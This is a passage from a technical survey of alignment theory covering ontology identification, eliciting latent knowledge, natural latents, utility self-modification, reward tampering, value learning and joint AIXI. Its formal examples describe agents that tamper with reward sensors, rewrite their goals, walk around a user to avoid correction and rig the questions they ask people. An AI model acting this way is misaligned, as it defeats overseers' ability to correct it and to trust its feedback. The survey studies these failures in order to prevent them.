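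Programmers might try to fix the vocabulary in advance. *Ontology identification* explores this idea with a version of AIXI that considers only universes made of classical atoms. Each universe's description marks a carbon atom with the number 6, followed by a list of the atoms it is bonded to, so counting diamonds is trivial. But none of the agent's hypotheses can describe a quantum world directly. If it runs quantum experiments, the simplest hypothesis that fits the results is a universe of classical atoms containing an enormous computer, also made of atoms, that simulates quantum physics and sends the output to the agent's webcam. The agent would then try to maximise diamonds in the universe outside that computer, and it is hard to predict what it would do in ours.

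This agent never has an ontological crisis in de Blanc's sense, because its utility function always has an input. It behaves exactly like an agent that does believe in quarks but assigns the same utility to every universe made of them. Such an agent cares only about diamonds in universes where carbon is fundamental.

A sensible agent would presumably decide that a carbon atom had always been a nucleus with six protons, and keep making diamonds. The article calls this step utility rebinding and states that nobody has even a candidate formula for it. De Blanc's criterion is arguably such a formula, but only for models small enough to write out as matrices. Soares calls de Blanc's work preliminary and expects the match between the goal's terms and an accurate model to be convoluted and full of edge cases.

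Carbon-14 is such a case. It forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but has two more neutrons. The old definition of diamond doesn't settle whether diamonds made of carbon-14 count, so an agent that has just learned about neutrons must decide. *Ontology identification* compares this decision to asking how much chimpanzees matter, once we know that minds consist of parts and that chimpanzees have some of them. Rebinding therefore involves a value judgement as well as a search for the right structure. A University of Tartu thesis, *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (2016), argues that the term "ontology identification" covers many problems of different difficulty, including those that arise when a model becomes finer or coarser.

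The problem would probably appear long before an agent discovered new physics. A real machine could not model an aeroplane atom by atom, so it would model wings for aerodynamics and atoms for chemistry. Even finding a more efficient way to represent diamonds could mean that its utility function no longer refers to them.

The article proposes allowing only models that the designers can read. These could be written in a causal language, such as networks of variables with arrows from causes to effects. A program could then search the model for whatever causes pictures of diamonds, or for things bonded to four others of the same kind in a tetrahedron, and repeat the search after every update. The search could still fail if the best network only simulated another program that did the actual modelling. If several things matched, the agent could ask its programmers, provided it could still find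 the programmers in its new model.

### Asking the model where the diamond is

Designers could also train the model to answer questions about a diamond, instead of searching the model for one. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, examines this approach for neural networks. In its example, an AI operates a vault that protects a diamond. One network predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, people judge how good the predicted videos look, and the AI carries out the sequence whose video looks best. This amounts to a utility function over predicted observations, so the AI may choose a plan in which a thief takes the diamond and leaves a screen showing a picture of it.

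The predictor must represent the screen in some form to have predicted the picture. Christiano and colleagues therefore add a second output, the reporter, which reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They train the reporter on cases simple enough for people to know the answer.

Two different reporters would score perfectly in this training. One, the direct translator, converts the predictor's variables into human terms. If the predictor records what is at every point in space, the translator finds the diamond's coordinates and checks whether they lie inside the vault. The other, the human simulator, uses only the predicted video and predicts what a person watching it would believe. The two give the same answers whenever people can tell what happened, but differ when the tampering is too clever for people to detect, which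 is when the answer matters most. If the people who label the training cases make mistakes, training will favour the simulator, because it copies those mistakes.

The report is structured as a game in which a "builder" proposes a training method and a "breaker" describes a case in which it would fail. One method is to penalise complicated reporters, which could discourage the simulator because it has to contain a whole model of human reasoning. This fails for a large enough predictor, because that model has a fixed size while the translator grows with the gap between the two ontologies, eventually becoming more complicated than the simulator.

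Another proposal is to penalise reporters that wait for the final video, because a translator can answer as soon as the predictor has worked out where the diamond is. The breaker then imagines a thief who first rigs the camera perfectly and decides later whether to steal. Once the camera is rigged, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, so a reporter that predicts human beliefs can answer "yes" before the thief has decided. Making people better informed would not be enough either. With help from other AI systems, they could adopt the model that predicts best, but this model might have no variable for diamonds, in which case people would face the same ontological crisis that de Blanc described for artificial agents.

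*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* later reported a more encouraging result. The researchers trained language models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Simple linear classifiers applied to the models' internal activity could usually still recover the right answer. But these models had learned from human text, and people already knew the answers to the questions, so the experiment did not test a model whose concepts differ from ours.

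A utility function over environments could use an honest reporter's answers as the input it lacks, in place of the video. Christiano and colleagues require correct answers only where a wrong one would be unambiguously wrong, which leaves out cases like carbon-14. They think this may be enough, because a person could use such answers to judge the next 24 hours, especially whether the people at the end of them are alive and free from manipulation. The person would then choose which of these possible people to trust with the next choice, most likely a future version of themselves. Repeating this many times would lead to someone wise enough to judge the far future, using concepts that nobody has today.

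### When two models must share a variable

De Blanc's method looks for the best available translation, even if that is a poor one. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when an exact translation must exist. They consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observables, $X_1$ and $X_2$, but may explain them by different latent variables, which the agents infer rather than observe. Each agent's latent variable must fully account for the connection between $X_1$ and $X_2$, so that once its value is known, neither observable gives any further information about the other. Wentworth and Lorell call this condition mediation.

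Suppose two boxes each contain a ball and a numbered ticket. The balls always have the same colour, and the numbers are random and unrelated. Alice's latent variable is the colour, which satisfies mediation because the boxes are independent given the colour. It also satisfies redundancy, because either box alone reveals it. A variable that meets both conditions is a natural latent.

The colour must be a function of whatever variable Bob uses to explain the boxes. Once the value of Bob's variable is fixed, the two boxes are independent. The colour can be read off either box alone, so it is then independent of itself, which means it must be constant given Bob's value. *Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* gives another short proof, using the algebra of information theory.

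No other choice would give Alice this guarantee. If her variable were the colour plus the first ticket's number, it would still explain the connection, but Bob might store only the colour, and nobody could recover the number from that. More generally, Bob can use the whole contents of either box as his variable, so Alice's must be a function of each box separately, which is the redundancy condition.

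The result tolerates small errors. In one example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000 and notes which side came up more often in each. Knowing the second batch leaves an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about the majority in the first. The theorem guarantees that knowing the coin's bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about that majority.

This result helps with de Blanc's temperature-keeping agent. In a gas at equilibrium, any sizeable chunk is enough to determine the temperature, and chunks that are far apart are almost independent once the temperature is known. Temperature is thus approximately a natural latent. If a quantum model makes the same predictions about two such chunks and explains their connection, temperature must be approximately a function of the model's variables, even if the model contains no atoms. Programmers who defined utility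 over temperature would know that a translation existed, but they would still have to find it.

This does not work for every goal, because many pairs of variables have no exact natural latent. One exists only if the observables obey some strict constraint and are independent once its value is known. The redundancy condition also limits which observables designers can safely use, because it makes an exact natural latent a function of each observable. If the observables are images from the agent's own two cameras, a utility function over the latent is a utility function over observations, and the agent can raise its utility by forging both images. To rule this out, designers would need observables outside the agent, such as two pieces of the same diamond, and the old and new models would already have to agree about those. *Condensation and relevance* (Demski, 2026) describes natural latents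 and a related theory, condensation, as sharing this dependence on a few agreed variables.

### When the new model predicts something else

Alice and Bob make the same predictions, whereas an agent usually changes its model because the new one predicts better. Wentworth and Lorell had already shown in 2024, in *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*, that slightly different predictions do not always lead to slightly different latents.

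The counterexample is a channel that carries a million random bits. Alice is almost certain that the output copies the input, and Bob is almost certain that the output is unrelated noise, but each gives the other's view a probability of about $2^{-50}$. Their predictions therefore diverge by only about 50 bits. Yet Alice's natural latent is the entire million-bit message, while Bob's is empty because he thinks the input and output are unrelated. If Alice's utility function depended on the message, 50 bits of evidence could leave her with a model that contains no latent for the function to refer to.

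Choosing a different latent partly fixes this. Each agent redraws every observable at random, given the values of the others, and uses the redrawn copy as its latent. The two latents still differ by about a million bits, but what a given value implies about the channel now differs by only about 100 bits. Wentworth and Lorell later proved a general bound for this construction. They call the bound mediocre because it weakens as the number of variables grows.

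Some readers doubted that the counterexample showed a fault. One pointed out that a short report of a decisive experiment should be able to overturn a theory of the brain. Another argued that people with two incompatible theories keep a separate set of concepts for each and weigh the theories against each other. Mennen's formula can accommodate this, since it scores each program separately and then averages the scores. The designers would need to define the goal for every theory, but evidence for one theory over another would change only the weights.

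### Concepts that split

Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation covers whole systems of concepts. *Condensation* (Demski, 2025) explains it through an information desk whose clerks answer questions from notebooks. Each notebook has tags for the questions it helps to answer. When a visitor asks one or more questions, the clerk fetches every notebook with a matching tag. The aim is to minimise the total text fetched. Copying the same material into two notebooks wastes text when a visitor needs both, so fluid mechanics and population growth should share a notebook on differential equations. Eisenstat proved that if two people organise the same information nearly perfectly in this sense, they can approximately translate their concepts into each other's.

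Gillen and Chiang (2026), in *A summary of condensation and its relation to natural latents*, show that the agreement between two natural latents is a special case of this result. The match is looser in the general case, where each concept in one system is a function of both the corresponding concept in the other and the broader concepts above it. A utility function over diamonds might therefore need to take "diamond", "crystal" and "solid" as inputs in the new model.

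In *Research directions in condensation*, Eisenstat (2026) asks how widely such theorems apply and calls for less artificial examples than the current ones, in which each observation is a sum of dice rolls. He also discusses a random walk, a quantity that moves up or down by chance at each step. Two people can summarise the same walk by its values at different sets of moments. No variable in one summary then matches a single variable in the other, but a few variables in one together determine a variable in the other with reasonable confidence. Designers who had defined utility over one variable would have to redefine it over several and accept some error.

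*Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) treats it as normal for a concept's boundaries to change. It represents an agent's experience as a string of symbols and its concepts as parts of a description of that string. As explanations compete to predict more, concepts can split, merge or get new names. On this view, an agent that learned about isotopes might replace "carbon" with two equally legitimate successors. A translation from the old concept to the new ones could identify both, but the designers would still have to tell the agent how much a carbon-14 diamond is worth.

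## Can the agent rewrite its utility function or bias what it learns to value?

Even if designers decided what a carbon-14 diamond is worth, they would have to store that decision in the agent's memory, where a capable agent might overwrite it. They could instead let the agent learn the answer from people, but then the agent might influence what people tell it.

### Why an agent would leave its goal alone

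Dewey and Hibbard both argue that an agent has no reason to change its utility function if it judges every future by the function it has now. An agent that values diamonds, for example, would refuse to switch to a function that gives every future the maximum score, because it would then have no reason to make diamonds.

Hibbard proved a version of this in 2012. In his model, a policy returns two things after each history $h$: an action, and the policy the agent will use from then on. The agent starts with the policy $\pi^*$ that always picks the best pair:

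$$\pi^*(h) := \arg\max_{a,\,\pi}\; v(\pi, ha)$$

Here $v(\pi, ha)$ is the discounted utility the agent expects, by its current utility function, if it takes action $a$ and then follows $\pi$. Handing over to another policy could have a strictly higher value than keeping $\pi^*$ only if the replacement did better after at least one possible observation. But after that observation, $\pi^*$ already picks the best action and the best successor available, including any that the replacement would pick, so no replacement can do better.

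The proof assumes that the environment cannot read or alter the agent's program, that the agent changes itself only for a strict gain, and that it discounts the future by the same factor at every step. An agent that always looks exactly three steps ahead violates the last assumption. At the next step it will care about a moment that it now ignores, so it has a reason to replace itself with an agent that looks only two steps ahead.

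### Three agents and a bug in a chess program

Many agents do not plan in the way this argument requires. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, compared three agents that can choose a new utility function along with every ordinary action. At step $t$, the agents value a plan as follows:

$$\text{Hedonistic:}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\text{ig}}\Big[\sum_{k \ge t} \gamma^{k-t}\, u_{k+1}(h_k)\Big]$$

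$$\text{Ignorant:}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\text{ig}}\Big[\sum_{k \ge t} \gamma^{k-t}\, u_t(h_k)\Big]$$

$$\text{Realistic:}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\text{re}}\Big[\sum_{k \ge t} \gamma^{k-t}\, u_t(h_k)\Big]$$

Here $h_k$ is the history up to step $k$, $u_k$ is the agent's utility function at step $k$, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor below 1. The expectation $\mathbb{E}_{\text{ig}}$ is calculated as if the agent's current policy will choose all later actions, whereas $\mathbb{E}_{\text{re}}$ uses the policy the agent will have at each later step.

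In their example, an agent plays chess through a text interface and gets a utility of 1 for a win. A bug in the interface lets it submit a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. Suppose each step is one game, the agent wins 60% of its games, and $\gamma$ is 0.99, so a utility of 1 at every step gives a discounted total of 100. Under the new function, every move is equally good, so suppose the agent would win only 5% of its games after the replacement.

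| Agent | Value of keeping the function | Value of replacing it |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 60 | 100 |
| Ignorant | 60 | 60 |
| Realistic | 60 | 5.55 |

Everitt and colleagues proved that these preferences hold in general. For a hedonistic agent, switching to a utility function that always returns 1 is an optimal policy after any history. An ignorant agent is indifferent because it does not foresee that the change will affect its actions, so it may harm itself by accident. A realistic agent adopts only policies that do as well as its original policy, judged by its original utility function. It may still rewrite its code to run faster, for example.

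The result for the realistic agent is stronger than Hibbard's. He proved that at least one of the best policies does not modify itself, which is also true of the ignorant agent. Everitt and colleagues showed that all of the realistic agent's best policies are safe in this sense, regardless of how the agent breaks ties.

Heinisch and her commenters had discussed similar agents three years earlier. Her Agent 1 resembles the ignorant agent, her Agent 2 resembles the hedonistic agent, and the agent her commenters sketched resembles the realistic agent. AIXI is an ignorant agent because it plans as if its future self will always maximise the same sum.

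The theorem about realistic agents assumes that neither the agent's predictions nor its utility function depend on which changes it has made to itself. This assumption fails in Soares's Botworld game, where an opponent reads the robot's program before deciding whether to trade, and the robot benefits from rewriting its program. The theorem also covers only the utility function, not the percepts it scores. If the chess agent's utility is the reward it receives, a realistic agent will keep that function, but it may still alter the chess program so that every game counts as a win.

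Realistic planning has its own drawbacks. If the designers made a mistake in the utility function, the agent will resist their attempts to correct it. If they meant the function to change as the agent learned more about their wishes, the agent would rather turn itself into one that does not learn. It may also remove any built-in tendency to explore, since exploration usually lowers expected utility.

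### Judging plans by the current reward function

The same choice arises for agents whose reward comes from a program that their users can update. In their 2021 paper on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues write $R(S_t; \Theta_t)$ for the reward in state $S_t$ under the reward function in force at that time, which has parameters $\Theta_t$. At step $k$, a standard agent maximises the expected value of the sum on the left. Their alternative, which goes back to Schmidhuber's work on the Gödel machine, uses the sum on the right:

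$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t; \Theta_t) \qquad\longrightarrow\qquad \sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t; \Theta_k)$$

The agent now scores every future state with the reward function it has when it plans. It cannot raise that score by rewriting the function, because its actions affect only later versions.

How such an agent treats updates depends on whether it foresees their effect on its own behaviour. In a small grid world, the user wants the agent to bring diamonds to a goal area. The reward function mistakenly starts out giving +1 for each rock there and −1 for each diamond. The user corrects both numbers when the agent steps on the user's square, which lies on its direct route. Two other squares let the agent flip the numbers itself.

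A standard agent sets both numbers to +1 and collects both rocks and diamonds. An agent that uses its current reward function and foresees the correction walks around the user to avoid it and collects rocks, because a corrected successor would remove the rocks again. An agent that plans as if its current reward function will choose all its later actions has no reason to avoid the user, so it walks past, receives the correction and collects diamonds.

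The agent that ignores the coming change may act inconsistently, for instance by spending several steps moving rocks that it later has to clear away. It also does nothing to protect its reward function from accidents. Because it is indifferent to the correction, it would not go out of its way to get one, and would keep collecting rocks if the user stood in a far corner.

The guarantee assumes that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions and that rewards depend only on the state of the world. If an agent does foresee changes, a third assumption is needed to ensure that its only possible aim is to preserve its reward function. The function must carry no information about what will happen next. Otherwise the agent might alter it just to learn something from the user's reaction.

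Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, reached a similar indifference by compensating the agent for each change. When its utility function changes from $u$ to $v$, the agent's total utility becomes

$$U = v - \mathbb{E}(v \mid u \to v) + \mathbb{E}(u \mid u \to u)$$

apart from constants left by earlier changes. Here $u \to v$ means that the change goes through, and $u \to u$ means that a very unlikely random event blocks it for good. Suppose the agent could expect 5 by the old function if the change failed and 8 by the new one if it succeeded. After the change its expected total is 8 − 8 + 5 = 5. If it could expect only 2 by the new function, the total would be 2 − 2 + 5, which is again 5. The agent therefore gains nothing by hastening or blocking the change.

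Armstrong proved that this agent fully pursues $u$ before the change and $v$ after it. But before the change, it would sacrifice any amount of $v$ for a tiny gain in $u$. It also has no reason to maintain the equipment that delivers the change, or to include that equipment in other agents it builds.

### Dewey's value learner

Dewey proposed in *Learning What to Value* to make the search for the right goal part of the agent's goal. A value learner has many candidate utility functions, and the designers supply a rule for what counts as evidence about them. It chooses its actions by

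$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{h} P(h \mid h_{<k}\,a_k) \sum_{U} P(U \mid h)\, U(h)$$

where $h_{<k}$ is the history so far and $h$ is a possible complete history. The first probability is the agent's prediction of what will happen if it takes the action and then chooses well. The second is the designers' rule, which gives the probability that $U$ is the right utility function after that history.

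The inner sum scores each history by what the agent would believe at the end of it, so this agent has an incentive to learn. Suppose a robot's owner wants either the kitchen cleaned or the attic cleared, with equal probability. The robot has time either to clean the kitchen completely, for a utility of 1.0, or to clear part of the attic, for 0.4. If it doesn't ask which the owner wants, its best choice is the kitchen, with an expected utility of 0.5 × 1.0 = 0.5. If it asks and gets an honest answer, its expected utility is 0.5 × 1.0 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7, so it asks.

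The danger is that the robot might ask in a way that always produces the answer "kitchen". Dewey claimed that the axioms of probability rule this out, because an agent cannot expect its own actions to shift its evidence in a chosen direction. The relevant identity is

$$\sum_{h} P(h \mid a)\, P(U \mid h) = P(U \mid a)$$

Here $a$ stands for the robot's way of asking, which has no effect on what the owner wants, so the right-hand side is $P(U)$. After an honest question, the probability of "kitchen" is equally likely to rise to 1 or fall to 0, so its average stays at 0.5.

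| What the robot does | Expected utility |
|---|---|
| Cleans the kitchen without asking | 0.5 |
| Asks honestly | 0.7 |
| Rigs the question and takes the answer at face value | 1.0 |
| Rigs the question and treats the answer as uninformative | 0.5 |

Only the last way of treating a rigged answer satisfies the identity. If the robot knows that it will hear "kitchen", hearing it gives the robot no evidence, so the robot does better to ask honestly. Dewey's claim is therefore true when both probabilities in the formula come from a single consistent set of beliefs.

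The agent learns to predict its owner from experience, but the designers write the rule of evidence in advance, and nothing in the formula ensures that the two agree. If the rule is "believe what the owner says" and the agent learns how phrasing affects the answer, then phrasing the question to get a favorable answer is worth 1.0.

The self-modification theorems do not help here. The inner sum gives each complete history a fixed number, so a value learner is an agent with a history-based utility function. A realistic value learner would keep that function, including any mistake in the rule of evidence.

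### Cake or death

Armstrong calls this kind of manipulation motivated value selection. He illustrates it with an agent that gives equal probability to the view that it should bake cakes and the view that it should kill people. The agent can either bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can ask its programmers which view is right.

A naive agent judges its later actions by its present, divided values. If it asks and the answer is "cake", it will bake a cake, which it now values at 0.5. If the answer is "death", it will cause three deaths, which it now values at 1.5. Asking is therefore worth 1 on average. Without asking, it will cause three deaths and get 1.5, so it doesn't ask. The realistic agent refuses to learn for the same reason. Dewey's formula avoids the mistake in this case because the answer is part of the history. Under that formula, asking is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2.

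A subtler failure can still occur if the agent has worked out that the programmers will say "cake" but its values do not change until it hears the word. Asking is then worth 1 and not asking is worth 1.5, so the agent avoids asking even though it already knows the answer. If it could instead bake three cakes or cause one death, it would go to great lengths to hear the answer.

Armstrong's first remedy is a condition called conservation of expected ethics. For every candidate utility function $u$ and every action $a$, the agent must satisfy

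$$\mathbb{E}\big[P(u \text{ is right}) \mid a\big] = P(u \text{ is right})$$

An agent that expects to be told "cake" must already believe that "cake" is the right answer. This condition has the same form as the identity behind Dewey's claim, but here the designer must impose it, because the agent's rule for updating its values is not guaranteed to satisfy it.

Even this condition is too weak. Suppose cake and death are equally likely to be right, and the agent can produce either three of one or one of the other, but does not yet know which is easier. It will find out before it acts, so without further guidance it plans to make three of the easier one and expects 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. It then learns that if it asks, a reliable source will say that the harder option is right. It would then produce one of that option and get 1, so it prefers not to ask. Yet cake and death are still equally likely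 to be right, as the condition requires.

Armstrong therefore requires the equation to hold given any fact, such as "cake is the easy option". The agent then gains nothing by avoiding the answer, because its values already reflect it. Armstrong did not know how to build such an agent in general, and thought this stronger condition might be too strict to be useful.

### Learning a utility function from rewards

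A year later, Everitt and Hutter turned a version of this condition into a limit on what an agent may do. In their value reinforcement learning, the agent treats each reward as evidence about an unknown utility function, and values an action at

$$V(a) = \sum_{s} B(s \mid a) \sum_{r} B(r \mid s) \sum_{u} C(u \mid s, r)\, u(s)$$

The distribution $B$ contains the agent's predictions of the next state $s$ and the reward $r$, including the effects of any tampering. $C$ contains its beliefs about the utility function $u$, under the assumption that rewards have not been tampered with, so a reward of $r$ in state $s$ rules out every $u$ with $u(s) \neq r$.

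Without further limits, this agent is a reward maximiser. All the candidate utility functions consistent with a reward of $r$ give the state a utility of $r$, so the average utility equals the reward, however the agent obtained it.

In their chess example, the agent gives probability 2/3 to a utility function that scores a lost game at −1, and 1/3 to one that scores it at +1. Both functions score a neutral result at 0. The agent can lose on purpose and make its reward sensor always read 1. Only the second function is consistent with a reward of 1 for a lost game, so the agent becomes certain that it was supposed to lose. This plan therefore scores 1, while getting a neutral result without tampering with the sensor scores 0.

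To prevent this, Everitt and Hutter allow only actions that are "consistency preserving". In every state the action might lead to, the two distributions must give each reward the same probability:

$$B(r \mid s) = C(r \mid s)$$

With the sensor fixed, $B$ gives a reward of 1 probability 1, but $C$ gives it only 1/3 in a lost game, so the agent may not take this action. For the actions that remain, the expected beliefs about the utility function equal the present ones, and the value reduces to

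$$V(a) = \sum_{s} B(s \mid a) \sum_{u} C(u)\, u(s)$$

The reward no longer appears in the calculation. An honest loss is now worth 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, so the agent prefers the neutral result.

Designers who use this test do not have to list the ways of tampering with a sensor. Some tampering still passes the test. For example, a sensor stuck at 0 passes in the neutral state because both candidates predict 0 there, but the agent gains nothing by jamming it.

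Everitt and Hutter tried the idea in a toy world with 20 states and 10 candidate utility functions. An ordinary reward maximiser always chose a state where the sensor reported the top reward of 3. The constrained agent worked out $C$ from two states known to be free of tampering. Under most settings, the test then let it choose only states where the sensor worked properly.

The theorem covers a single action followed by a single reward, so the agent never acts on what it learns. It therefore doesn't cover the robot's honest question, which is worth asking only because the robot acts on the answer. The designers also need $B$ and $C$ to agree whenever the sensors are accurate, and how well the method works when $B$ and $C$ agree only roughly is an open question.

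### Rigging a question and choosing whom to ask

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, studied agents that take many actions while they are still learning their goal. As in Dewey's formula, a learning process gives each reward function $R$ a probability $P(R \mid h)$ after a complete history $h$. They call the process unriggable if the expected result,

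$$\sum_{h} P(h \mid \pi) \sum_{R} P(R \mid h)\, R$$

is the same for every policy $\pi$, and stays so from any point in the agent's life. A process is uninfluenceable if it also has the form

$$P(R \mid h) = \sum_{\mu} P(R \mid \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h)$$

where $\mu$ stands for the possible environments. The right reward function is then a matter of which environment the agent is in, and the history is only evidence about that. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable.

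In one example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer as a goal. Banking brings a reward of 10 and medicine a reward of 1. The child's rule can belong to any of the categories, depending on what the child believes about the parents.

| What the child believes | Learning process |
|---|---|
| The parents agree, but either answer is equally likely | Uninfluenceable |
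| Each parent's answer is like a separate coin toss | Unriggable, but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | Riggable |

In the last case, the child chooses a career by choosing whom to ask. If a separate coin toss decides each parent's answer, the child cannot favour banking, because both parents are equally likely to suggest it. But the right career still depends on whom the child asks, so it is not a fact about the world. If the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", asking the mother makes banking the right career, and asking the father makes it medicine.

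A learning process that the agent can influence but not rig still allows serious manipulation. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and its goal is for its own side to win. Before the toss, it can choose to reverse its goal, so that it wants the other side to win. Whether or not it does, the probability that its goal will be a win for white stays at 1/2, and the same is true for black, so the process is unriggable. But the agent will reverse its goal, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning. Armstrong's example of the harder option had the same structure.

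Rigging can even lead an agent to choose an action that is worse for every goal it might have. Suppose asking the mother lowers the child's reward by 1 whichever career is right. The child still asks her, because it then gets 10 − 1 = 9 as a banker instead of 1 as a doctor. Armstrong and colleagues proved that an agent never makes such a sacrifice if its learning process is unriggable. They also proved that for any riggable process, some relabelling of the reward functions will lead the agent to make one.

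They also proved a partial converse. If the set of possible environments is large enough, then for every unriggable process there is an uninfluenceable one with the same expected reward function after every history. The two lead to the same behaviour, but the uninfluenceable one may contain strange goals. For the child whose parents' answers are separate coin tosses, one such process has a reward function of 1.5 times the banker's reward minus half the doctor's in a world where both parents say "banker".

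A more practical repair is to define the agent's goal by what would have happened without the agent. An agent told to maximise whatever reward function someone will put in an envelope in an hour can write one itself and put it there. If the agent is instead told to maximise the function someone would have written had nobody turned the agent on, a forged note gives no evidence of what that function is.

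Armstrong and colleagues tested this in a grid world where each step carries a penalty of 0.1 and the father stands closer to the agent than the mother. One agent adopts the answer of whichever parent it asks first, and stays evenly split between the two careers if it asks neither. The other, a counterfactual agent, uses the answer the mother would have given if the agent had gone straight to her. The researchers treated the mother's answer as correct and evaluated both agents against it.

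| Parents' answers | What the first agent does | Its true reward | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| It knows the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| It knows both will say "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Separate coin tosses | Asks the father and obeys | 2.45 | 5.0 |

In the middle case, the agent expects 0.5 × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9, because its values stay evenly split unless it asks. The counterfactual agent already accepts the answer it would have received by asking, so it goes straight to the doctor's stethoscope.

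### What uninfluenceable learning costs

These guarantees mostly concern which goal the agent ends up with rather than how it learns that goal. Everitt and colleagues (2021) showed that an agent that learns the intended reward function directly can have only one reason to interfere with the user's feedback, which is to make it more informative. This result requires assumptions like those for the current reward function. Designers usually want informative feedback, but the agent might get it by forcibly interrogating the user.

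Direct learning depends heavily on the designers' account of how feedback relates to the user's real wishes. The agent never observes those wishes, so it cannot correct the account from experience. One suggestion is to assume that users pursue what they want roughly rationally. But this assumption no longer describes the feedback if the agent has manipulated it. A wrong account can also lead the agent to dismiss a genuine correction as uninformative.

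The counterfactual method avoids part of this difficulty, because an agent can learn how its users update reward functions and predict what they would have done under a harmless policy. But the agent may ignore a real correction if the users made it only because of something the agent actually did.

Armstrong and colleagues expect that a learning process will almost certainly be riggable if people can modify it while the agent is running. Designers who want an uninfluenceable process therefore have to decide a lot in advance, including what counts as "asking" and what counts as a "parent" in the agent's world. Everitt and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the agent learns in an uninfluenceable way but plans as if nobody will ever change the learning process. The agent then has no reason to resist such a change, and if the learning goes wrong, the users can replace the process with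 one that always returns the current reward function.

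## Can AIXI be rebuilt to model itself as part of the world?

Like AIXI, a value learner treats its actions as inputs that reach the world from outside. AIXI's candidate programs take these actions as input and output only percepts. The most direct way to include the agent in its own hypotheses is to have the programs output the actions too, so that one universal distribution predicts the whole history. Wyeth and Hutter call the resulting agent joint AIXI. It plans with the same alternating maxima as AIXI but takes its predictions from the joint distribution. Theorists had usually assumed, without proof, that this approach would fail.

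### When an action counts as evidence

AIXI changes the weight of a program only when a percept arrives. Joint AIXI's programs also predict actions, so it changes their weights whenever it considers an action. If program $i$ starts with weight $w_i$ and gives probability $\nu_i(ha)$ to the history $h$ followed by the action $a$, its new weight is

$$w_i(ha) = \frac{w_i\,\nu_i(ha)}{\sum_j w_j\,\nu_j(ha)}$$

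Programs that expected the action gain weight, even if the action affects nothing.

Suppose two programs have equal weight. In the first, the agent presses the left button 90% of the time and both buttons give a reward of 1. In the second, it presses the right button 90% of the time and both buttons give 0. The choice of button doesn't affect the reward in either program, so AIXI would value both buttons at 0.5. But if joint AIXI presses left, it is probably in the first program's world, so it values left at 0.9 and right at 0.1.

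Philosophers call this way of choosing evidential decision theory. The agent takes the action that would be the best news about the world, whereas causal decision theory counts only what the action causes. Evidential reasoning looks like wishful thinking in the case of the two buttons, but it looks more reasonable in a world that contains other agents with the same program, because the agent's choice is then good evidence about theirs.

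### A world that only echoes

AIXI learns to predict its percepts if the true environment is among its hypotheses. Joint AIXI has no such guarantee, because it chooses its actions by maximising, and possibly none of its hypotheses can reproduce those choices. Wyeth and Hutter therefore study the worst case, in which an adversary picks the actions.

Their test world has two actions, 0 and 1, and returns a reward equal to the action. They adapt a 2011 theorem by Tor Lattimore, Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane to prove that for some sequence of actions, joint AIXI never becomes reliably confident that the reward will equal the action. The product of the probabilities it gives to the successive correct rewards falls to zero. For AIXI, this product stays above a fixed positive number, because one of its short programs outputs each action it receives as the reward.

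Normalising the distribution removes this failure. Suppose the distribution assigns probability 0.6 to the next symbol being 1 and 0.1 to it being 0, with the other 0.3 missing because some programs print nothing more. Normalising divides both figures by 0.7, which gives about 0.86 and 0.14. Wyeth and Hutter prove that the normalised version learns to predict every deterministic environment that keeps producing percepts, whatever actions the adversary picks.

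Together, the two theorems show that the original predictions stay below 1 only because of the missing probability. After normalisation, the probability of the correct echo tends to 1, so the probability of the wrong echo must tend to 0. Joint AIXI therefore keeps expecting that the percepts might stop, but does not come to expect the wrong echo. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that normalisation also works for environments that involve chance, though this is an open question.

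Neither theorem settles how joint AIXI would behave when it picks its own actions. Only an incomputable sequence of actions can cause the failure. Joint AIXI may well produce incomputable sequences, but nobody knows whether any of them would cause the failure. Even if it perfectly predicted the results of the actions it takes, it could still be wrong about actions it never tries, as AIXI can.

### Asking an oracle about itself

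Joint AIXI's difficulty is that the agent is harder to compute than its hypotheses. Making the hypotheses more powerful does not help by itself. If they were programs that could consult a device that answers questions about ordinary programs, an agent that chose optimally among them would need a stronger device, and so on. A reflective oracle ends this regress because it answers questions about programs that consult the same oracle. Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced reflective oracles in 2015.

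Given a program, an input and a number $p$, the oracle compares $p$ with the probability that the program outputs 1 on that input. It answers "yes" if the probability is greater than $p$ and "no" if it is smaller. If the two are equal, the oracle may answer at random.

A program can ask the oracle whether its own probability of outputting 1 is greater than 1/2, then output 0 if the answer is "yes" and 1 if it is "no". Any fixed answer would be wrong, because "yes" would make the program always output 0 and "no" would make it always output 1. The only consistent solution is for the oracle to toss a fair coin. The program then outputs 1 exactly half the time, and the oracle may randomise only when the probability equals the threshold in the question. If the program asked about 0.7 instead of 1/2, the oracle would have to answer "yes" 30% of the time.

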